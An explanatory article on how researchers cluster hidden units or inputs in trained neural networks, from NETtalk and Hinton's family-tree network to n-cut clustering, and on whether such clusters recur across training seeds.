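# Clusters of Hidden Units in Trained Neural Networks, and Whether They Recur After Retraining

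## Hidden units, their clusters, and what it means for a cluster to recur

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a letter or an image, into an output by passing numbers through many simple computing units. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the connections between units until the outputs are good enough, and researchers then examine the finished network to work out what its parts do. Since single units are often hard to interpret, researchers also group units into clusters, or group inputs by the responses they cause, and look for groups that match something recognisable, such as vowels and consonants. When they retrain the same network from a different random start, it usually performs about as well but has hidden units that look different. Whether the clusters recur depends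 heavily on how researchers define a cluster and what they count as recurrence.

### What a hidden unit computes

At any moment a unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, uses the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any total x to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two incoming activations are 1 and 0.5, their weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is −0.5. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the activation is about 0.73. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while activations change with the input.

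Some tasks are impossible without hidden units. The classic small example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams describe a solution with a single hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are on. Its connection to the output has a weight of −2, enough to cancel the two inputs and keep the output off. When they trained a network of this shape from random weights, it reached a different solution after 558 passes through the four input patterns. Its hidden unit turned on when neither input was on. Both networks give the right output for all four patterns, but their hidden units detect different patterns.

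Training runs the training inputs through the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and adds up the squared differences into an error E. It then changes each weight w by −ε ∂E/∂w, a small step in the direction that lowers the error, where ε sets the step size, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The starting weights are small random numbers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes one network whose starting weights lay between −0.3 and 0.3. The randomness is necessary because if all weights began equal, all the hidden units in a layer would have the same activation, receive the same correction and remain copies of one another. Random differences allow the units to specialise and influence which unit ends up with which role. In practice, a single number called the seed fixes these random choices and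 others, such as the order of the training examples. Retraining means training the same architecture on the same data from a different seed.

The training error depends only on the outputs, and the task does not specify the activations of the hidden units, which is what Rumelhart and colleagues meant by calling them hidden. A unit that responds only to vowels therefore does not reduce the error by being easy to describe. Calling it a "vowel unit" is a researcher's hypothesis, formed after training from the unit's weights or activations. Hinton went further and argued that whether a concept is represented by one unit or many depends on the vocabulary used to describe it, since one can always invent terms under which each unit stands for exactly one thing.

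### Clustering the units and clustering the inputs

Researchers use "clustering the hidden units" to mean two different operations. The table below uses invented numbers to show the activations of four hidden units in a network that reads single letters.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| e | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| y | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
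| t | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each column records how one unit responds to all the letters. Comparing columns yields unit clusters, such as units 1 and 2, which are both most active on "a" and least active on "t" and "d". Each row records how the whole layer responds to one letter, and comparing rows yields input clusters, such as "t" and "d". The same software can find both kinds of cluster if the table is transposed, as PyKale's course page *K-means and hierarchical clustering* points out.

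A unit cluster is a list of parts of the network, so a researcher can switch those parts off and see how the output changes. An input cluster is a list of letters, and it may not correspond to any separate part of the network. For example, all four units contribute to the closeness of "a" and "e". A vowel cluster among the rows is therefore not evidence of a group of vowel units among the columns.

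### Building the cluster tree

The most common way to find either sort of cluster is agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Stanford University's lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning* describe the algorithm, which starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. A tree called a dendrogram records the merges, and the height of each join shows how far apart the two clusters were when they merged.

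The closest rows are those with the smallest Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The rows for "t" and "d" differ by 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1 (ignoring signs), so their distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. This is the smallest of the ten distances, so these two letters merge first. The letters "a" and "e" merge next, at a distance of 0.35. The letter "y" is still alone, and what happens to it depends on the linkage, the rule for measuring distance between clusters with several members. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs.

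| Merge | Single linkage | Average linkage | Complete linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t with d (0.14) | t with d (0.14) | t with d (0.14) |
| 2 | a with e (0.35) | a with e (0.35) | a with e (0.35) |
| 3 | y joins a, e (0.39) | y joins a, e (0.54) | y joins t, d (0.60) |
| 4 | all letters (0.58) | all letters (0.95) | all letters (1.28) |

All three columns use the same activations. The row for "y" is close to "e" (0.39) and far from "a" (0.70), with "t" and "d" in between (0.58 and 0.60). Single linkage measures the distance to a cluster's nearest member, so it groups "y" with the vowels. Complete linkage measures the distance to the farthest member, so it groups "y" with the consonants.

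To get clusters from a dendrogram, one cuts it at some height and keeps the branches below the cut. Cutting at 0.5 gives two clusters under single linkage and three under complete linkage, where "y" is still by itself. According to Stanford University, choosing the number of clusters is a difficult problem with no agreed-upon method. Another caution is that the procedure always returns a tree, even when the data are random numbers.

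For the columns, the choice of distance matters even more. Units 2 and 3 are the closest pair by Euclidean distance, at 0.54, mainly because both have weak activations. But their activations add up to 0.3 on every letter, so one falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Units 2 and 3 correlate at −1, which makes them as far apart as possible by this measure, while units 1 and 2 correlate at 0.99 and units 3 and 4 at 0.97. Clustering on correlation distance (1 minus the correlation) therefore gives one pair that responds more to vowels and one that responds more to consonants, while clustering on raw Euclidean distance begins by joining two units that respond in opposite ways. Rescaling every column to the same mean and spread removes this disagreement, because the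 squared Euclidean distance then becomes proportional to 1 minus the correlation. A comparison of clusters from two networks has to use the same distance, scaling, linkage and cut for both, or it will pick up differences in method.

### Why unit numbers mean nothing across runs

Write the output of a network with one hidden layer as a sum over its units:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here x is the input, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, σ is the fixed curve, and aⱼ holds the weights leading out of the unit. If we swap units 2 and 3, moving each one's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights with it, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so the output is unchanged for every input. This is permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and states it for networks with many layers.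 If we reorder the rows of one layer's weight matrix and its biases with a permutation P, and reorder the columns of the next layer's matrix to match, the two reorderings cancel.

A layer of 80 units, the size of the hidden layer in the early text-to-speech network NETtalk, has 80! equivalent orderings, about 7 × 10^118. Ainsworth and colleagues put the figure at 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and at 10^55109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. By comparison, their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. Only the seed determines which of these orderings a training run reaches, so unit 12 of one run and unit 12 of another have only their position in the file in common. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that the attention heads in a layer of a transformer, the architecture behind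 current language models, can be reordered in the same way.

Reordering the hidden units does not change the clusters, however. The squared distance between two rows of the table is a sum over units, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum, so the input clusters stay the same. The unit clusters also keep the same members, under new numbers. If runs differed only by a permutation, comparing them would only require matching up their units.

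The function a network computes sometimes nearly determines its weights. Zhao and colleagues report theorems showing that, under certain conditions, two networks with tanh units that compute exactly the same function have the same weights, up to reordering and flips of sign. Retrained networks seldom compute exactly the same function. They agree on the task to within some error and can differ on everything else. Hinton remarked that there are typically a very large number of "qualitatively different perfect solutions". The exclusive-or networks above are an example, since no reordering will turn a detector for "both" into a detector for "neither".

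### Three levels of recurrence

After retraining, one can look for the same single units, the same groups or subspaces, or the same arrangement of inputs. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes features that are individually similar across networks from sets of features that span similar spaces even though the individual features don't match.

Level one concerns single units. The test runs the same inputs through both networks, then pairs each unit of one with a unit of the other so that the paired activations agree as closely as possible overall. Ainsworth and colleagues find this pairing by solving a linear assignment problem, for which fast exact algorithms exist. A unit recurs if its partner's activations closely match its own across many inputs, preferably inputs that weren't used to choose the pairs. The match must be closer than chance would produce,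 because the best of 80 candidates will look fairly similar even when the unit has not recurred.

Level two requires a group of units, or the subspace they span, to recur. A group recurs if the second network contains a cluster that is active on the same inputs, even if that cluster has five units and the original had three. Li and colleagues used one-to-many and many-to-many matching for cases like this. Recurrence of the subspace is a looser requirement. For example, a second run might have two units, one equal to half the sum of units 1 and 4 in the table and the other to half their difference. The sum unit has activations of 0.45, 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50, and its highest correlation with any of the original four units is 0.45, so it has no convincing partner. Yet adding the two new units gives back unit 1 exactly, and subtracting the second from the first gives back unit 4, so the subspace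 has recurred in full. Sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that rewrite activations as sums of learned features, behave similarly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that rarely reappear across seeds still span reproducible subspaces.

Level three ignores the units and compares the rows, to test whether inputs that lie close together in one network are also close together in the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank versions of this test by strictness. The strictest requires all distances between inputs to agree. A weaker version requires only the same ranking of distances, and still weaker ones require the same nearest neighbours or the same single-linkage dendrogram. If no two distances are tied, the same ranking guarantees the same neighbours and the same dendrogram, but the reverse does not hold. Two networks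 with matching dendrograms may therefore space their inputs quite differently.

Success at level three does not require success at level one. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes separately trained networks whose inputs form the same clusters in nearly the same layout when each network's main directions of variation are computed separately. The match disappears when the directions from one network are applied to the others. Success at level two also does not guarantee success at level three. If the difference unit in the imaginary second run is shrunk to a tenth of its size, the two units still span the same subspace, but "a" now lies slightly nearer to "t" than to "e".

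Perfect performance does not guarantee any of this. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden units on exclusive-or, a task with four inputs, and obtained six distinct solutions in two families. The similarities among inputs are almost uncorrelated between the families, so recurrence fails at level three.

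A single pair of runs is weak evidence at any level, since two seeds can agree or disagree by chance. Shi and colleagues address this in two ways that also apply to units and groups. First, they compare a score with its average after shuffling one network's inputs, which shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Second, they call agreement reliable only if independently trained pairs pass the test with at least a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. In this sense, a claim that a cluster recurs is a claim about how often it does so, and it should specify the level, the test and the number of runs.

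## Weight diagrams and cluster analysis in the first small networks

In the 1980s, researchers first tried to work out what hidden units do by looking at their weights, which worked for very small networks. For larger ones, they clustered activations instead, which led them to claim that something recurs after retraining even when the units do not.

### Hinton diagrams and the family-tree network

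Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and should turn on the output unit of everyone who fits, in this case Colin's two aunts. Each person has their own input unit, so nothing in the input marks anyone as Italian or old. All the information about the person passes through a layer of six hidden units, too few to give each of the 24 people a separate one.

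To see what these six units had learned, Hinton drew each incoming weight as a rectangle, white for positive and black for negative, with an area that shows the weight's magnitude. Researchers now call such pictures Hinton diagrams. Each hidden unit has a panel of 24 rectangles, with the English people in the top row and their Italian counterparts directly below. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so that person's weight and the hidden unit's bias determine the hidden unit's activation. The panel therefore shows how the hidden unit responds to every person.

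Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Another unit encodes the branch of the family. It is unit 6 according to Hinton and to Rumelhart and colleagues, but unit 4 in Hinton's 1989 survey, which may reflect a different run or an error. Most units respond to an English person much as they do to the Italian in the same position, so what the network learns about one family carries over to the other.

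None of the six units separates men from women. Hinton found this surprising at first, but explained that the task doesn't require the distinction. Each of the twelve relationship words, such as "father" and "niece", already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. In the separate group of six units that receives the relationship as input, one unit encodes only the sex of the answer. A word like "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the sex of the first person too.

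The panels are easier to read than those of an ordinary network because Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update. A weight that does little to reduce the error decays towards zero, so the large rectangles mark the connections that matter. This procedure, called weight decay, acts as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which can favour splitting one unit's function between two. If each of the two has weights half as large, the penalty for each original weight w falls from w² to (0.5w)² + (0.5w)² = 0.5w². Hinton noted that pairs of units sometimes developed very similar weights for this reason. Two units in one cluster may therefore be near-copies that together act as a single detector.

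Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights, using 100 of the 104 facts in the two trees for training and the other four for testing. One network got all four right and the other got three. The paper does not compare their hidden units, so it does not show whether the second network also had a nationality unit.

The six panels show 144 weights. The text-to-speech network NETtalk has 16,240 weights into its hidden layer, and seven of its input units are on at once, so no single rectangle shows how a hidden unit responds. Deeper layers are harder to interpret because their incoming connections come from other hidden units whose roles are also unknown. Retraining produces a different-looking set of diagrams. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, complain that these diagrams are often most notable for their complexity and for how much they vary between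 networks that learned the same problem.

### NETtalk and its three random starts

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. Text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network gives the sound of the middle letter, using the other six as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units represent articulatory features, which describe how a speaker makes a sound (with the lips, with the vocal cords vibrating, with the tongue high), and the other five encode stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 18,629 weights, made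 up of 18,320 connections between layers and a bias for each of the 309 units.

The network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed had learned the 1,000 most common English words and gave the right phoneme for 95 per cent of letters. About 16 of its 80 hidden units were strongly active for any given input, and most of the rest were nearly inactive. A few units had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities at once. Adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight barely affected performance, even though the average size of a weight was only 0.8.

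Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked for structure in the layer as a whole by sorting the training examples by letter-to-sound correspondence, so that "c" as in "cat" and "c" as in "city" counted as different items. They averaged each hidden unit's activation for each correspondence, which gave a table with 79 rows, one per correspondence, and 80 columns, one per hidden unit. They then clustered the rows by Euclidean distance with complete linkage. The top division of the tree separated vowels completely from consonants. Vowel correspondences grouped mainly by letter, while consonants grouped in a mixed pattern that depended more on similarity of sound.

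Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The resulting weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details. They reported that they could not find individual units that served the same function in different networks, although patterns of activity in groups of units did. They concluded that researchers should look for invariant properties in "functional groupings". For the same reason, they doubted that the detailed wiring between neurons in the brain would reveal how a circuit works.

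Both parts of this result are weaker than they seem. Different weights are unsurprising, because renumbering 80 hidden units is enough to make two identical networks look unrelated. Sejnowski and Rosenberg do not describe a systematic search for the best pairing of units, so it is unclear how many counterparts such a search would have found. The agreement between the trees rests on only three networks. Even if only 37 per cent of training runs produced this hierarchy, three independent runs would all produce it about one time in twenty.

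### From clusters of inputs to groups of units

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also drew a conclusion about groups of units (columns) from a clustering of inputs (rows). The invented networks below show why this inference fails. Each has four hidden units and reads the same four letters.

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
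| e | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The distances between letters are identical in network A and network B. The two vowels are 0.57 apart, as are the two consonants, and each vowel is 0.89 from each consonant. Any method of clustering by distance will therefore produce the same tree for both networks, with vowels on one branch and consonants on the other.

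In network A, a single unit, A1, produces this division. If we hold A1 at zero, the two vowels are still 0.57 apart but only 0.40 from the consonants, and the vowel cluster disappears. In network B, every unit is on average 0.4 more active for vowels than for consonants, and holding any one of them at zero leaves the vowels and consonants in separate clusters. So a recurring tree shows that the layer as a whole keeps vowels apart from consonants, which is recurrence at level three, the arrangement of inputs. It does not show whether one unit, a small group or the entire layer produces the separation.

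NETtalk may still have had such groups. Only about 16 units were strongly active at a time, and at least one responded only to vowels, so a set of vowel units is quite plausible. Showing that it recurs would take a different analysis. One could cluster the columns in all three networks and compare the members' responses, or switch off a suspected vowel group and check whether performance drops more on vowels than on consonants. Researchers now use this second method to study groups of units in larger models.

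### How much of the vowel map was already in the spelling

The tree could also recur because all three networks learned from the same words, with desired outputs that already treated vowels and consonants differently. In NETtalk's output code, vowels turn on units for tongue height. The stress units also mark stress levels on vowels, while other letters receive arrows that point towards the stressed syllable. Training on these outputs therefore gives a network much of the distinction between vowels and consonants that the cluster analysis finds.

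*Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) removed this hint by training a version with a separate output unit for each phoneme, so that the outputs no longer described how sounds are made. The network learned 16,000 dictionary words and got 90 per cent of phonemes right on 1,000 new ones. For each of 48 phonemes, Rosenberg averaged the activation of each of the 80 hidden units over the cases the network got right, then clustered the phonemes by correlation distance. Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with two exceptions on the consonant side, so the main division does not depend on the outputs describing vowels and consonants differently.

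The order inside the branches did change. In the earlier analysis, vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. In this one, vowels grouped by place of articulation (whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth) and then by height, while consonants grouped around the letters that spell them. For example, one cluster held the sounds that the letter "t" helps to spell, as in "test", "thin" and "this". The two studies differ in output code, distance measure, linkage and what they averaged, so it is hard to say which change caused the reversal. Averaging over all the spellings of a phoneme would by itself stop the vowels from splitting up by letter. The lower branches of such trees clearly depend on the researcher's choices.

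To check the vowel pattern, Rosenberg applied factor analysis, a method that summarises many correlated measurements with a few factors, to ten vowels. Three factors accounted for 68 per cent of the variance, and Rosenberg interpreted them as lowness, backness and frontness. A weighted sum of the three predicted the textbook values for place of articulation with a correlation of 0.96, and did equally well for height. The network also tended to confuse vowels that are close together in the mouth, which is consistent with this pattern.

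Rosenberg then ran the same analysis without a network and predicted place of articulation almost as well as the hidden units had. A count over the 20,000-word dictionary gave the percentage of times that each vowel is spelled with each letter, and factor analysis of this small table predicted place of articulation with a correlation of 0.95. The back vowels in "boot" and "book", for instance, have similar spellings. The vowel in "boot" is spelled with "o" 46 per cent of the time and "u" 51 per cent, and the vowel in "book" divides evenly between the same two letters. In English, vowels made in similar ways tend to have similar spellings, a regularity that Rosenberg had not seen described before. A network that learned only these spelling patterns could therefore appear to have worked out how the mouth makes vowels.

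The spelling table predicted height less well, with a correlation of 0.79, which was not statistically significant. With four factors and ten vowels, chance alone would typically give about 0.67. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height takes information from several letters. If so, a network given one letter at a time should be worse at learning it. The evidence that the network added structure therefore comes mainly from the heights of ten vowels.

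If counting spellings is enough to arrange the vowels from front to back, then networks trained on those spellings will probably agree on the arrangement, whatever their seeds. Their agreement is real, but it may reflect English more than how networks organise themselves. Tom and Schwartz, who rebuilt NETtalk at Purdue University and also trained it on a second language, likewise found that the results depend heavily on the statistics of the input. A more demanding test of recurrence would be to subtract the similarity already present in the inputs and desired outputs, then check whether the remainder also agrees between runs.

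### Words in the wrong cluster

Averages can hide how a network handles individual words, which Bullinaria examined in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*. The network, a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units, was trained on 2,998 words of one syllable. It pronounced all of them correctly, including the irregular ones, and 98.8 per cent of a set of made-up words. Clustering the averages for 65 letter-to-sound mappings gave a sensible tree that grouped vowels, consonants and silent letters separately, except that "k" with its ordinary sound ended up among the silent letters. Cluster analysis had given similarly sensible results elsewhere, including Elman's noun and verb clusters in a network that predicted the next word.

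The problems appeared when Bullinaria clustered 72 individual words containing the letter "i". The tree had one branch for the short vowel of "hit" and another for the long vowel of "pint". But "give" was on the long-vowel branch, next to "gibe", and "pint" was on the short-vowel branch, next to "tint". A whole family of words ending in "-ind" was also on the wrong branch. Since the network pronounced all these words correctly, its hidden layer must have distinguished them in some way the tree did not show.

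One reason is that the distances were all rather similar. The mean distance was 4.0 among the averages (standard deviation 0.6) and 3.8 among the "i" words (standard deviation 0.8). With so many units, points tend to be about equally far apart, so small differences decide the shape of the tree. Having too many units was only part of the problem, though, because when Bullinaria retrained the network with 30 hidden units, about the minimum for the task, the exception words still fell into the wrong clusters.

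The more basic reason is that the network does not use Euclidean distance, which counts differences in all hidden units equally. Its output units respond to weighted sums of the hidden activations, so a difference between two words can change the pronunciation if it occurs in a hidden unit with a large output weight, but has almost no effect in a unit with a weight near zero.

Suppose a network has two hidden units, and its output unit for the short "i" has weights of 20 and 0 from them and a bias of −10. The hidden activations are 0.6 and 0.9 for "give", 0.4 and 0.9 for "gibe", and 0.6 and 0.1 for "hit". The distance from "give" to "gibe" is 0.2 and from "give" to "hit" it is 0.8, so clustering joins "give" with "gibe". But the output unit receives a total of 2 for both "give" and "hit", which produces an activation of 0.88, and −2 for "gibe", which produces 0.12.

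Bullinaria tried several other methods before settling on one. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most, misplaced the same words, and its first three directions covered only 24 per cent of the variance. Discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates two given classes, was also misleading. With 160 words and 300 units, it separated the short and long vowels perfectly, but it did equally well after Bullinaria assigned the words to two classes at random. When units outnumber examples, some direction will separate almost any grouping, including ones the network has never learned.

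The alternative was to plot the words along the directions defined by the network's output weights. For each word, one calculates the total input to a phoneme's output unit before the logistic function is applied. Plotting the short vowel's total against the long vowel's puts every word in the correct region, including "give" and "pint". The plot also shows how narrowly the network gets each word right. "Pint" lies close to the border, as does "hive", which is spelled like "give" but has a long vowel.

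This explains the errors the network makes when it is damaged. When Bullinaria shrank all the weights and biases by the same factor, the points drifted across the plot in roughly parallel paths. Those near the border crossed it first, so the network began to mispronounce uncommon exception words before regular ones, often by pronouncing the exceptions as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of error.

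However, the projection is biased as a test of recurrence, because two retrained networks that both pronounce "pint" correctly must both place the word on the long-vowel side, whatever their hidden units do. Agreement about sides therefore shows only that the networks give the same answers, and only the positions within each region could provide further information. The method is also simple only when there is one hidden layer and one output unit for each phoneme. Bullinaria acknowledges that more complicated output codes make it much harder to use.

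### Contribution analysis

Sanger had proposed a method in 1989 that included output weights in the analysis while still examining individual units. As Shultz and Elman describe it, a hidden unit's contribution to an output is its activation times its weight to that output times the sign of the target, which is +1 if the output should be on for that input and −1 if it should be off. A contribution is positive if it pushes the output towards the right answer and negative if it pushes it away.

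When an output should be on, a hidden unit with an activation of 0.9 and an output weight of 0.2 contributes 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. A second unit with an activation of 0.1 and a weight of 5 contributes 0.5, nearly three times as much, although it would look unimportant in a table of activations. A third, with an activation of 0.4 and a weight of −2, contributes −0.8, which pushes the output away from the correct answer. If the activations are the same but the output should be off, the last factor is −1 instead of 1, so all three contributions change sign and the third unit becomes the most helpful.

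Sanger applied this method to a small version of NETtalk. The contributions form a three-dimensional array indexed by hidden unit, output and input. A slice for a single output shows which hidden units contribute to it, and a slice for a single hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to. Units that contribute to the same outputs can then be clustered together, even if their activations differ in size.

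Bullinaria used contributions to study when single units matter. If one contribution is larger than the sum of all of them, removing it reverses the output. In a simple test model, every input pattern depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, but none did when it had more than about 150. In large networks, then, there is often no single unit behind a particular answer, which is a good reason to study groups.

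Shultz and Elman extended the method and applied it to sets of three networks for each task. Their networks grew during training, adding hidden units one at a time as needed, so networks trained on the same task could end up with different numbers of units. The networks also had direct connections from the inputs to the outputs, and Shultz and Elman included the contributions from these connections. They applied principal component analysis to the contributions and compared the results across the three networks in each set.

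In a graded version of exclusive-or, the inputs are 100 pairs of numbers, and the output should be on when exactly one number is above 0.5. The three networks reached different solutions, varying somewhat in the number of hidden units and in the roles of the components. But in all three, the pairs fell into the same four clusters of 25, one for each combination of high and low numbers.

In another set of tasks, networks judged whether the sum or product of two numbers was greater than, less than or equal to a third. All three networks trained on addition formed three clusters, one for each answer. Networks trained on both operations also separated addition from multiplication. In the hardest task, which was to tell apart two interlocking spirals of points, the main components picked out an hourglass-shaped region in every network, but at a different angle each time. Shultz and Elman concluded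 that the networks varied in detail but drew all the important distinctions present in their training patterns.

Some of this agreement comes from the measure. The target is one of the three factors in every contribution, so the contributions are already partly divided by correct answer. Shultz and Elman saw the opposite problem in the spirals, where multiplying by the target's sign made points on opposite spirals look alike, and they considered leaving the sign out. The separation of addition from multiplication is more interesting, because neither operation is itself an answer. But an input unit indicated the operation, and a direct connection from that unit to the outputs could produce some of the separation without the hidden units. As with the vowels of NETtalk, most of the distinctions that recur were already in the training data.

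### Comparing networks by their distances

All these studies compared trees or plots by eye. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, used a numerical measure of similarity instead. Their method presents the same inputs to two networks and, within each, measures the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Five letters give ten distances, and the 79 correspondences of NETtalk would give 3,081. The method then correlates the two networks' lists of distances. Because each distance belongs to a pair of inputs, the method doesn't need to pair up units and can compare a network of three hidden units with one of thirty.

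Laakso and Cottrell found that networks trained on the same categorisation task developed similar hidden representations by this measure, even when they differed in the number of hidden units or in how their inputs were encoded. They applied this result to a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had proposed that what a network's state represents depends on its position relative to other possible states, in a space with one axis for each unit. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this gives no way to say that two people, or two networks, share a concept. Different networks have different units and so different axes. Comparing positions would first require matching the axes, and matching them by what they represent would assume the sameness of content that the theory was meant to explain.

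Correlating distances avoids this circularity, because "a" can be close to "e" and far from "t" in both networks even if they have no axis in common. Laakso and Cottrell offered their findings to defend Churchland against Fodor and Lepore. The findings answer the charge that no comparison is possible, but it is less clear that they establish sameness of content. A correlation measures degrees of similarity, so anyone who wants sameness still has to say how much similarity is enough. The comparison also relies on an outside observer who knows that both networks received the same inputs. A network that sorts faces and one that sorts cars could have exactly the same pattern of distances, and no one could tell from the distances alone which was which.

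Distances in two networks can also correlate highly when the networks share little structure. Suppose two networks each read five vowels and five consonants. In both, every vowel is at a distance of 3 from every consonant, and distances within each class average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the distances within classes in one network are unrelated to those in the other, the networks agree only on which letters are vowels, yet their distances correlate at about 0.96. Testing whether the finer structure recurs requires correlating only the distances within classes.

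Later tests suggest that the finer structure recurs on some tasks and not on others. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of networks, with Churchland's view in mind. Networks that categorised colours arranged them consistently, and in ways that matched how people judge colours. Different networks that categorised faces could arrange their categories differently, and the arrangements did not always reflect how similar the faces look. Good performance on a task therefore does not ensure that networks will arrange its categories in the same way.

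Comparison by distances became a standard tool after Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed it as a way to relate brain recordings to computer models without first matching units to recording sites. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete" with rival measures and treats what makes two neural systems alike as an open question. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers can draw the wrong conclusions about mechanism from similar distances. For example, the distances in the two invented four-unit networks above correlate perfectly, although the networks separate vowels from consonants in different ways.

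## Dividing a trained network's units into groups by weights, co-firing or effect

Two networks can arrange their inputs identically and still use their units differently, so finding which units work together requires clustering the units directly. Clustering requires a measure of how closely two units are related. Researchers have used the strength of the connections between units, their tendency to be active on the same inputs, and the similarity of their effects on the output. These measures can divide the same layer in quite different ways.

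### Strong connections inside, weak connections outside

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) group units using only the weights. They treat a network as a graph in which each unit, including the input and output units, is a point, and an edge joins two units in adjacent layers if the weight between them is not zero. An edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2. A good group has strong edges among its members and weak edges to everything else. Since units in the same layer have no edges between them, they end up in the same group by connecting to the same units in neighbouring layers. Such a group is more like a pathway through the network than a set of units that respond alike.

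The score for a division is the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, one takes the edge weight that leaves the group and divides it by the group's total edge weight, then adds up these fractions:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges between group Xᵢ and all other units. vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the edge weights of every unit in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

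Suppose units a and c feed units b and d. The weights from a to b and from c to d are 1, and the weights from a to d and from c to b are 0.1. Each unit then has a total edge weight of 1.1, so any two units have a combined total of 2.2.

| Groups | Weight leaving each group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2.2 | 2.00 |

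The first division is the best because it cuts only the two weak edges. The last division puts each layer in its own group, so every edge connects two different groups.

The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups. It is then the probability that an edge leads out of its group, if we pick the group at random and then pick one of its edge ends, with stronger edges more likely to be picked. For the best division above, this probability is 9 per cent.

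Real networks have too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method, spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix, A contains the edge weights, and D⁻¹ divides each row by that unit's total. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per unit, that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to units that are strongly connected to each other. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.82 and 2. The first eigenvector gives every unit the same number, so it doesn't divide them. The second gives 1 to a and b and −1 to c and d, which is the best division. Its eigenvalue equals the n-cut because the example is symmetric. To find k groups, the method takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, uses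 each unit's k numbers as coordinates, and sorts the points with k-means, an algorithm that forms groups around k centres.

### Comparing networks with their own shuffles

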